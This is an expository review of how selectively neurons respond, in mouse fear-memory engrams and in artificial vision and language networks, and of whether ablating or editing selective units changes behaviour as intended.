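Experiments on fear memories in mice come closer to a targeted edit. A mouse that hears a tone followed by a mild electric shock learns to freeze when it hears the tone again. This learning depends on the lateral amygdala, where only some neurons take part in any one memory. Neuroscientists call these neurons engram cells. *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023) lists four properties that researchers use to identify them: they are active during learning, change physically as a result, become active again at recall, and are necessary or sufficient for recall. Studies typically require at least two of the four.

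Han, Kushner and colleagues (2009), in *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, influenced in advance which neurons would become part of a fear memory. They used a virus to give a small share of amygdala neurons extra CREB, a protein that regulates memory-related genes and makes neurons more excitable. These neurons were about three times as likely as their neighbours to be active in the memory. The virus also activated a gene that made only these neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. After training the mice, the researchers killed these neurons by giving the mice the toxin.

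The mice then froze much less at the tone, and the memory did not recover in tests over the next 12 days. Killing a similar number of random neurons did not have this effect, so general damage to the amygdala did not cause the loss. The mice could also learn to fear the tone again, and others that lost their marked neurons before training learned normally. The remaining neurons could therefore support new learning, but these results do not show whether the dead neurons had also served other memories the mice already had, which someone editing a neural network would want to know.

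Later experiments support the idea that excitability helps determine which neurons become part of a memory. Guskjolen and Cembrowski report that suppressing the excitability of neurons that have extra CREB prevents their preferential recruitment, while making neurons more excitable by other means promotes it. Researchers have also found that silencing the engram cells of a fear memory only while the animal slept after learning prevented the memory from becoming stable, but silencing them during later waking periods did not.

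A mouse that stops freezing has not necessarily lost the fear memory. Drugs that block protein synthesis soon after learning cause amnesia, but Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) found in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* that activating the engram cells with light can still bring the memory back. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) call an engram silent when the usual cue no longer retrieves the memory but direct stimulation does. Someone who edits a neural network and tests only the original question could similarly conclude that the edit removed the answer when it only blocked one way of reaching it.

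### Two memories in the same neurons

Memories formed close together in time often share engram cells. Schaeffer (2021) summarises earlier findings that this overlap links the memories, much as the representations of associated people share concept cells in the human temporal lobe. Killing the shared neurons should therefore damage both memories. Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, asked whether intervening on the connections between neurons could remove one memory and spare the other.

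Researchers trained mice to fear a tone of 7 kilohertz and, five hours later, one of 2 kilohertz. The two memories shared neurons in the lateral amygdala, but the tones activated different groups of neurons in the auditory cortex, which sends signals to the amygdala. The memories therefore differed in which synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another, carried each tone's signal to the shared neurons.

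To target only one set of neurons, the researchers used mice in which neurons active during learning are labelled with a light-sensitive protein, unless the mice receive the drug doxycycline. They withheld the drug while the mice learned the first tone and gave it again before the second, so light affected the neurons that carried the 7-kilohertz signal but not those that carried only the other signal. A separate test confirmed that five hours on the drug was enough to stop the labelling.

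The researchers checked that the mice feared both tones. They then shone 900 brief pulses of blue light, one per second, onto the amygdala, where the labelled neurons connect to the shared cells. This slow rhythm weakens the active synapses. According to the funding agency JST, the mice afterwards no longer feared the 7-kilohertz tone but still feared the 2-kilohertz one. Rapid bursts of light, which strengthen synapses, also affected the recall of only the targeted memory.

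A second method gave the same result with drugs. The researchers played one of the tones to make the mice recall that memory, and then injected the amygdala with anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, and a peptide called tat-beclin. The mice lost the memory they had just recalled and kept the other, although the drugs reached the cells that both memories shared. In mice trained on a single tone, anisomycin alone weakened the memory, but stimulating its input with light still made them freeze. After the combination of drugs, stimulation no longer worked, which suggests that the memory had gone from that circuit instead of becoming silent. (A later erratum by Abdou, Shehata and colleagues replaced a duplicated image but left the data and conclusions unchanged.)

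Abdou and colleagues conclude that shared cells link memories, while the strengths of particular synapses distinguish them. For example, an amygdala neuron might have activity w₇x₇ + w₂x₂, where x₇ and x₂ are the signals from the two tones and w₇ and w₂ are the strengths of the synapses carrying them. Deleting the neuron removes both terms, but reducing w₇ shrinks only the first. Two memories can therefore share every neuron in an area, and one can still be edited without changing the other, as long as their signals arrive through different synapses.

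The same reasoning applies to a neuron in a language model, which responds to an input x according to its match with the key, x·k. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are vectors of length 1, and each has a match of 1. An editor can stop the neuron from responding to a by subtracting a from the key. The match with b then becomes

b·(k − a) = 1 − a·b.

If the inputs are at right angles, a·b is zero and the response to b does not change, but the match with b falls by 30 per cent when a·b is 0.3. The mouse experiment was a favourable case because the two tones activated different neurons in the auditory cortex. Tones of nearly the same pitch would probably share more of their input, so erasing the memory of one might weaken the memory of the other.

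### How far the results carry over to artificial networks

None of these experiments shows what happens when a single selective neuron is silenced. Muscimol acts on every neuron near the needle, whatever it responds to, and an electric current activates a cluster of cells. Even the fear experiments, which select cells by their role in a memory, change many of them. A successful result therefore supports targeting the right group of neurons or synapses, not relying on one highly selective cell.

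Evidence from people is also sparse and inconsistent. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews cases in which surgeons had placed electrodes on the visual cortex. One patient saw a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a site that also responded most strongly to blue-purple. Stimulation at two-thirds of the face-selective sites in one study either caused face-related hallucinations or briefly disrupted patients' ability to name familiar faces. In another study, stimulation through an electrode over a well-known face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. The patients may have differed, but it is also hard to know how much tissue the current reaches. Strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex sometimes produces a second spot of light elsewhere in the visual field, possibly because the current has spread to a neighbouring region.

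Unwanted effects are harder to measure in animals than in a language model. A mouse that stops freezing at one tone but still freezes at another has passed one test of specificity, but researchers cannot test everything else it has learned. With a model, they can run thousands of unrelated prompts before and after an edit, then restore the original weights exactly. They can also set one artificial neuron's activation to zero without directly changing any others.

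Some of the difficulties in brains therefore come from imprecise tools and need not arise in artificial networks. For example, electric current spreads, and the effects of neighbouring cells in MSTd cancel out. But even a perfectly precise tool cannot change behaviour by silencing a neuron that the network does not use, such as the second of the two correlated neurons.

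## How is selectivity measured, and how selective are units in artificial networks?

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit's response to a million images or billions of words, which is impossible with electrodes. They still have to summarize those responses as a selectivity score, and common measures can give the same unit very different scores.

### Four measures and an example

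Some studies of vision networks use the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, modelled on indices from neuroscience. For a network that sorts images into classes, such as teapots and school buses, it compares a unit's mean response to its best class, μ₁, with its mean response to all the others, μ₀:

(μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

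If responses are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class.

Precision and recall treat the unit as a detector, with every response above a threshold the researcher chooses counted as a detection. Precision is the share of detections that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the unit detects. A fourth measure, the standardized difference, divides the gap between the two means by the standard deviation of the responses, so the same gap yields a larger value when responses vary less.

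Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, and one unit responds at 1.0 to every teapot and to 5 per cent of other images, and not at all to the rest. Its mean responses are 1 for teapots and 0.05 for other images, so its selectivity index is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. In a million images it detects all 1,000 teapots, so its recall is 100 per cent. But it also responds to 49,950 of the other 999,000 images, so its precision is 1,000/50,950, or about 2 per cent. The standardized difference is also high, because responses to the other images have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.22, which puts the two means 4.4 standard deviations apart.

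Precision is so low because teapots are rare, and the other three measures don't account for rarity. In a network with ten classes, the same unit would have a precision of 69 per cent. With 1,000 classes, teapots would make up half of its detections only if it responded to no more than about 0.1 per cent of other images, and its index would then be 0.998.

Silencing this unit changes its output on about 50 non-teapot images for every teapot. The index does not show which images these are or how strongly the unit responds to them. They could be scattered across all the classes, or they could be every image in 50 classes, in which case the unit would help represent 51 classes. A unit that responded at 0.05 to every non-teapot image would also have an index of 0.90, but its precision would be perfect at a threshold of 0.5.

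The index can also miss information that a unit carries about many classes at once. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity index of units but increased the information they carried about an image's class.

### "Object detectors" in vision networks

Real units show the same disagreement. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded about 5,200 of its units on the 721,536 images it classified correctly. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object.

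By that test, one unit detects monarch butterflies. Monarchs make up 59 of its top 60 images, and its selectivity index is 0.92. But those 59 are 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 of the others do not activate the unit. When the threshold is lowered to the level that best balances including monarchs and excluding other images, about 99 per cent of the images that exceed it show something else.

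In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their top 60 images. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activated a unit more than any image from another class did. The highest share for any unit in the network was 8 per cent.

These units are still selective for something. Gale and colleagues think the butterfly unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Changing the unit might therefore edit the network's use of that feature, but it would be a poor way to edit only what the network does with monarchs.

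In earlier work by Jeffrey Bowers, one of the authors, recurrent networks learned units that perfectly separated one word or letter from the rest, but not when they handled one word at a time. AlexNet sees one image at a time, so it never faces the superposition catastrophe, which may be why it has no such units. But the recurrent networks were also far smaller, and Gale and colleagues accept that size could explain the difference.

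Network Dissection (2017) instead tests whether a unit responds at the place in an image where a concept appears. It uses about 60,000 images in which every pixel has labels such as "red" or "bus". For each unit and concept, it counts the pixels where the unit is active and the label is present, then divides by the number of pixels where at least one of these is true. The unit counts as a detector if the result exceeds 0.04, so two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their area. Gale and colleagues examined the top-scoring bus unit in each of three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the units met the older 75 per cent criterion. We can therefore infer little from a high score about what else activates a unit.

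### Probing neurons in language models

Text has no fixed set of classes, so researchers choose a property, label examples of it and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the probe to a few neurons, or to just one. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

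Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one kind of text, such as French, patents or code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron was active at the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The French neuron also responded to French names in non-French text, which shows how hard it is to say exactly what such a neuron detects.

High scores could still be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but by raw count, fewer than half of its activations were on these titles, and the rest were on section headings. As with the teapot unit, the score was high because it did not account for how rare the target was among everything the neuron might respond to.

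Comparing precision with recall can reveal how a label is wrong. A neuron with high recall and low precision may be polysemantic or may detect something broader than the label. One neuron that seemed to detect passive verbs, for example, also responded to nearby prepositions. A neuron with high precision and low recall probably detects something narrower than the label.

Newer models have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched for neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons they selected had a mean AUC of 0.988, which means that an example containing the phrase activated the neuron more than one without it about 99 per cent of the time. But the text that activated each neuron most almost never contained the right phrase. In Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons because it divides its feed-forward layers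 into separate "experts", it did so for 20 per cent of phrases.

### The same neuron in different datasets

A unit's label can also depend on the text that a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated single units in BERT, an early transformer. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, its top examples were sentences about characters handling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

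The researchers also showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a unit, but in only 14 per cent of random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns as often as single units did.

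Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the few that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the group that lies furthest in a given direction differs between datasets. The units in this study were coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence, not neurons inside a feed-forward layer, so there was less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

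But feed-forward neurons can mislead in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "prime factors" from other phrases containing one of its words. In a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. When they tested one of these neurons on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a list of its top examples would have left out nearly everything else it responds to.

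Some labels do hold in new data. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, took two neurons that responded to JavaScript in a general collection of text and used each to pick out JavaScript from a separate collection of code in several languages. One achieved an F1 of 0.98, while the other scored 0.09, little better than the 0.06 for a random choice. Someone editing the network with only the first dataset could have given both neurons the same label.

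### How common are selective units?

Selective units appear in networks trained in very different ways. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network trained on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet. The network developed a face detector that worked even when faces moved, changed size or turned. It also became sensitive to cat faces, which made it famous for a "cat neuron". In 2021, researchers described neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that respond to a person or idea in photographs, drawings and written words, much as concept cells do. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) reviews neurons in language models that respond to grammatical properties, such as one that is active at verbs in the simple past tense.

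Such examples do not show what share of units is selective. One indirect approach is to count the neurons that recur when a model is retrained from different random starting weights, since these are more likely to reflect something in the data than an accident of training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activity correlated with it most. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer, and called a neuron universal if the average excess was above 0.5.

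Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in the small one. Most of the neurons that passed had a clear interpretation. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons dedicated to a rare feature. Some responded to a particular word or letter, others to a position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic such as Canada.

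Many universal neurons also had near-duplicates within the same model. Few were exact copies, and the researchers suggest that some duplicates respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rare ones. If so, silencing the whole group to leave no spare copies could affect different rare inputs for each neuron silenced.

The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison at several stages of training the small model. At the last stage, 11.3 per cent of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7 per cent with 0.5 and 2.4 per cent with 0.6. With the threshold at 0.5, the share had risen from 4.7 per cent earlier in training.

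Dravid and colleagues extended the count to models with up to 30 billion parameters. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart, with no minimum correlation, so the shares they found can't be compared with those for GPT-2. Between two training runs of the same model, 17 per cent of neurons matched in the smallest size (517 of 3,072) and 5 per cent in the largest they tested this way (5,178 of 98,304). Across model families, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls by about 60 per cent.

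Their results also suggest that matched neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest do not, but the evidence is indirect. In language models, they measured whether a neuron's output vector favours a small set of tokens, which describes the neuron's output rather than what activates it. In vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether a neuron's top 20 images shared one feature, and the butterfly unit in AlexNet would probably pass that test.

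### Searches for dedicated units in 2026

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for dedicated neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. Knauer and Rodner gave the model emergency department records and four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care. For each group of diagnoses, they ranked the neurons by how much their activity revealed about whether a patient had a diagnosis in that group, and gave higher-ranked neurons a higher score. A neuron's selectivity for a group was that group's share of the neuron's total score across all groups.

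The highest value was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations; a grandmother cell would score close to 1. The best candidates reached statistical significance on only two of the four tasks, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. The 0.73 may overstate the neuron's selectivity, because values tend to be higher when a study includes fewer concepts. A neuron can also rank first for a diagnosis while carrying little information about it, if the other neurons carry even less.

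A search for units dedicated to one thing can also miss units that matter to several. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), three methods that look for neurons specific to a single language missed the neurons for Chinese. A method that allows for sharing found them, and 93.3 per cent of them also served at least one other language, most often Japanese. Silencing these neurons to stop a model from writing Chinese might well damage its Japanese.

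Other recent work suggests that neurons are more orderly than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 feed-forward neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, although this does not show that any of these neurons is used only for that task. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If so, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may be selective for something broader that researchers have not yet named.

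Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a few learned features at a time. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as these features, but over their full range of activations they were clearly harder. An editor could therefore restrict steering to when a neuron is very active, leaving its weaker, more mixed responses alone. But a strict threshold can miss most of the target. For example, the butterfly unit's 60 strongest responses included only 5 per cent of the monarchs.

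## Does a unit's selectivity predict what removing it does?

A selectivity score describes what a unit responds to, but someone editing a network needs to know how the network will behave without that unit. In image classifiers, researchers have removed units one at a time and compared the resulting damage with each unit's score.

### Overall accuracy and individual classes

Morcos and colleagues tested this in 2018 on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and photographs in the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set each unit's activation to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on new images. In the digit network, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (rank correlation 0.095). For CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation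 came from early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and left open whether units selective for simpler features would give the same result. The damage also depended on the method of removal. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing units at their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero.

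Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also looked at each class separately. In a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

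Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing the bed unit lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which is a total of 73 points across all the classes, including 38 from youth hostels and bedrooms. If removing a less selective unit lowered accuracy by half a point in every class, overall accuracy would fall further, but no class would be badly hurt. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal affected overall accuracy and the more it affected the worst-hit class.

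The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some loss by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing real units with removing random directions. They rotated a layer's axes at random, removed one of the new directions and rotated the rest back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit did, so the units are specialised. How specialised they are depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the last convolutional layer with dropout, which switches off units at random during training, removing any one of its units did much less damage to particular classes.

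These results only partly support editing through selective units. A simple classifier used each unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class would be hurt most by removing the unit. In copies of the network it had not seen, it was right for 38 per cent of units, which is far better than chance with 365 classes but still wrong for most units. Removing one unit also rarely comes close to eliminating the network's ability to recognise a class. To lower a class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, the researchers had to remove about ten units, chosen by how much their removal hurt that class.

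Xin et al. (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, studied recurrent networks that label text. Dropping an arbitrary neuron had little effect on overall accuracy, but dropping the neurons specialised for one label predictably reduced accuracy on that label.

### Training for and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that removing single units could not settle whether selectivity matters, because other units may carry the same information. They therefore changed the selectivity of whole networks during training. Training adjusts a network to minimise a quantity called the loss, and they added a term to it:

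loss = classification error − α × average selectivity index

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

They trained an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the extra term, its units had an average selectivity index of 0.35 and it classified 51.6 per cent of test images correctly. With α at −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α at −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy was only about 25 per cent.

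The penalty on single units' selectivity could in principle shift that selectivity to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had made these less selective too.

Image classifiers can work well with little selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. Similarly, in the fear experiments, mice that lost the marked neurons before training learned normally, but mice that lost them after training lost the fear memory.

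Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) suggest that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from a brief period when the network needed them. This would explain why networks learn selective units even if they can later do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they tracked the selectivity of units in a 50-layer network through 90 passes over ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell again over the next few. Penalising selectivity from the start of training made the network clearly less accurate, but a penalty that began after the first pass did little harm.

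Ranadive and colleagues also removed units from trained networks, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units first did less harm than removing units at random. In the last group of layers it did more harm, probably because these layers supply the class information that the network uses to decide. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in later layers between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it, but they removed units one at a time, which can miss the effect of units that duplicate one another. Ranadive and colleagues measured accuracy over all classes, so they could have missed damage to particular classes from removing selective units in earlier layers.

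### Selective units that are barely active

Differences in how active units are may explain part of the mismatch. The selectivity index is a ratio, so a unit that responds at 0.01 to teapots and never to anything else gets the maximum score of 1. Removing that unit barely changes the next layer's input unless its outgoing weights are very large.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested selectivity and activity together in four image classifiers. For a given class, they sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how much more they responded to that class than to others and by how active they were overall. They trained a linear probe on each group to see whether its activity revealed the class. They also removed each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

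The probes did best on groups that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. But removal did the most damage when a group was both selective for the class and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For "junco", a kind of bird, removing a group never lowered the class by more than 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, some less selective groups also mattered.

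A probe can use a unit that is almost inactive when a picture shows a bookcase, because the low activity helps identify the class. But setting that unit to zero changes little for pictures of bookcases, because its activity is already close to zero. A unit can therefore have a high probe score even though removing it has little or no effect on the class. Hayne and colleagues removed groups of units, so their results do not show how well activity and selectivity predict the effect of removing a single unit.

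### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the best-known selective unit in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one unit closely tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on its activation sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment. The control was imperfect, as one of the sample reviews with sentiment fixed to negative begins "Great little item."

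In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the sentiment neuron and trained a new classifier on the remaining units. Across four sets of reviews, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 0.7. Classifiers that used only the sentiment neuron were 0.8 to 3.2 points less accurate than those that used all the units. On one of the datasets, they also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these were more accurate than the classifier that used only the sentiment neuron.

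The unit therefore carries a lot of information about sentiment, but so do the other units combined. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after each deletion, so they tested whether the information was available elsewhere, not whether the language model relied on the unit when it wrote text. Their result is compatible with successful steering, because fixing a unit at a strong value can change what a model writes even if other units carry the same information. Someone could use the sentiment neuron to make the model write only favourable reviews, but deleting it would not remove the model's information about sentiment.

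### Neurons for words and neurons for meanings

A unit may also be selective for something other than what an editor wants to change. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) studied words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". A neuron that is active for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may simply detect the word, even though it looks polysemantic.

In a test of 407 ambiguous words, the sets of feed-forward neurons active at a word were more similar when two sentences used the same word in different senses than when they used different words with the same meaning. This held in all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, although the influence of the word itself generally weakened in later layers. Sparse autoencoders also separate the senses imperfectly. In those trained on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, two small language models, 18 to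 36 per cent of the learned features active at an ambiguous word responded similarly to both of its senses.

Ait Hou and Hwa classified neurons by the standardized difference between each neuron's responses to the two senses. They called a neuron sense-selective if the difference was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was fairly active. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in any layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective. A probe using only these neurons identified the right sense 91 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for random neurons and 42 per cent for sense-blind ones.

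They then removed 142 neurons of each kind from GPT-2 by replacing each neuron's activation at the ambiguous word with its average. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and averaged the results over 53 words. The last column gives specificity, their term for the size of the difference between the effects on the two senses.

| Neurons removed | Change for sense A | Change for sense B | Specificity |
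|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |

On average, removing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones and about five times as specific as removing random ones. Most of this advantage comes from sense B. For sense A, removing selective neurons was only about twice as specific as removing random ones, and removing random neurons lowered perplexity on sense-A sentences by slightly more than removing selective neurons changed it. The result for sense A is therefore hard to distinguish from the ordinary effect of disturbing 142 neurons. GPT-2's word choices give clearer support. The model chose words that fitted the right sense 73 per cent of the time, and this fell by 8 points without the sense-selective neurons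 but by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether using the distinction improves knowledge editing. They used the weight-editing method ROME to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word and measured how well the edit spared the other sense. Ordinary ROME edits scored 0.519 for selectivity. Edits confined to sense-selective neurons scored 0.540, and edits confined to sense-blind neurons scored 0.512.

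The difference between 0.519 and 0.540 is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but it is an improvement of only 4 per cent. Even at the layer where the restriction helped most, the gain was 0.046. The lower score for sense-blind neurons suggests that limiting an edit to fewer neurons does not help by itself. Edits confined to a random set of neurons of the same size would have been a better test, but the study did not include them.

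The extra effect of removing sense-selective neurons also shrinks in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing them changed predictions three to five times as much as removing the same number of sense-blind or random neurons. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. These figures measure the size of the change, not its specificity, but they suggest that a result from GPT-2 is a poor guide to what the same edit would do in a large model.

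### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also have little effect because later components compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer and by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

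In most layers and on most prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. A fall at least that large would be expected, because the replacement also disturbs every later layer that uses the output. When the researchers disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it by less. If the disabled layer contributes 3 points to the score and later layers add 2 in response, the score falls by only 1 point, and the layer looks a third as important as it is. The compensation was usually partial, and it occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which might have made it robust to missing parts.

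Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the compensation is at work all the time, rather than coming from backup components that switch on when something fails. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, strongly influenced the answer. Giving the core the activation it has for the opposite kind of statement cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53 to 57 per cent.

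They then varied the strength of the core's signal, λ. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core does not distinguish true from false, and −1 when its signal is reversed. The contribution of a later neuron to the right answer was close to a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

If γ is negative, the neuron always works against the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Suppose the core adds 10 points to the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 4 in response. Removing the core removes both effects, so the net loss is 6 points. The counterweight appears to compensate for the removal, but it is only responding to a weaker signal in the same way as before.

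Of the 81 later neurons and other directions that the core could affect, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion may not be typical, because the researchers selected candidates whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between, as expected if nothing switches on suddenly. How well the two neurons' weights matched partly predicted how strongly they were coupled, so an editor might be able to look for counterweights before removing anything.

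In this case, selectivity helped identify neurons with a large effect. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because their activity separated true from false statements most sharply. But the statements in each pair differed in only one attribute, so the experiment does not show what else these neurons do.

Counterweights may not explain all compensation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers worked with a 410-million-parameter model and removed, one after another, ten attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) that retrieve information from earlier text. As they did, other heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less and less, as counterweights would, and backup heads contributed more. But when the researchers removed only the signal that passes directly from the retrieval heads to the backup heads, the backup heads did not contribute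 more, so their response must depend at least partly on a less direct route.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding the components that compensate for a removal by first removing a set of components and then testing which of the remaining ones have become important. Someone editing a network could use this method to find units that would restore an unwanted behaviour, but removing each additional unit has its own side effects.

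### Parameters that matter to everything

Some parameters have enormous effects even though they are not selective for any particular content. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) describes one such parameter among the 13 billion in LLaMA2-13B. It is part of a normalisation step and scales one dimension of the residual stream for every token, whatever the text is about. Multiplying it by four made the model answer the prompt "Fudan University is located in" with nonsense, and multiplying it by ten raised the model's perplexity to more than 4,000. Changing the corresponding parameters for two other dimensions had no noticeable effect, and neither did changing the parameter for the same dimension in the first layer.

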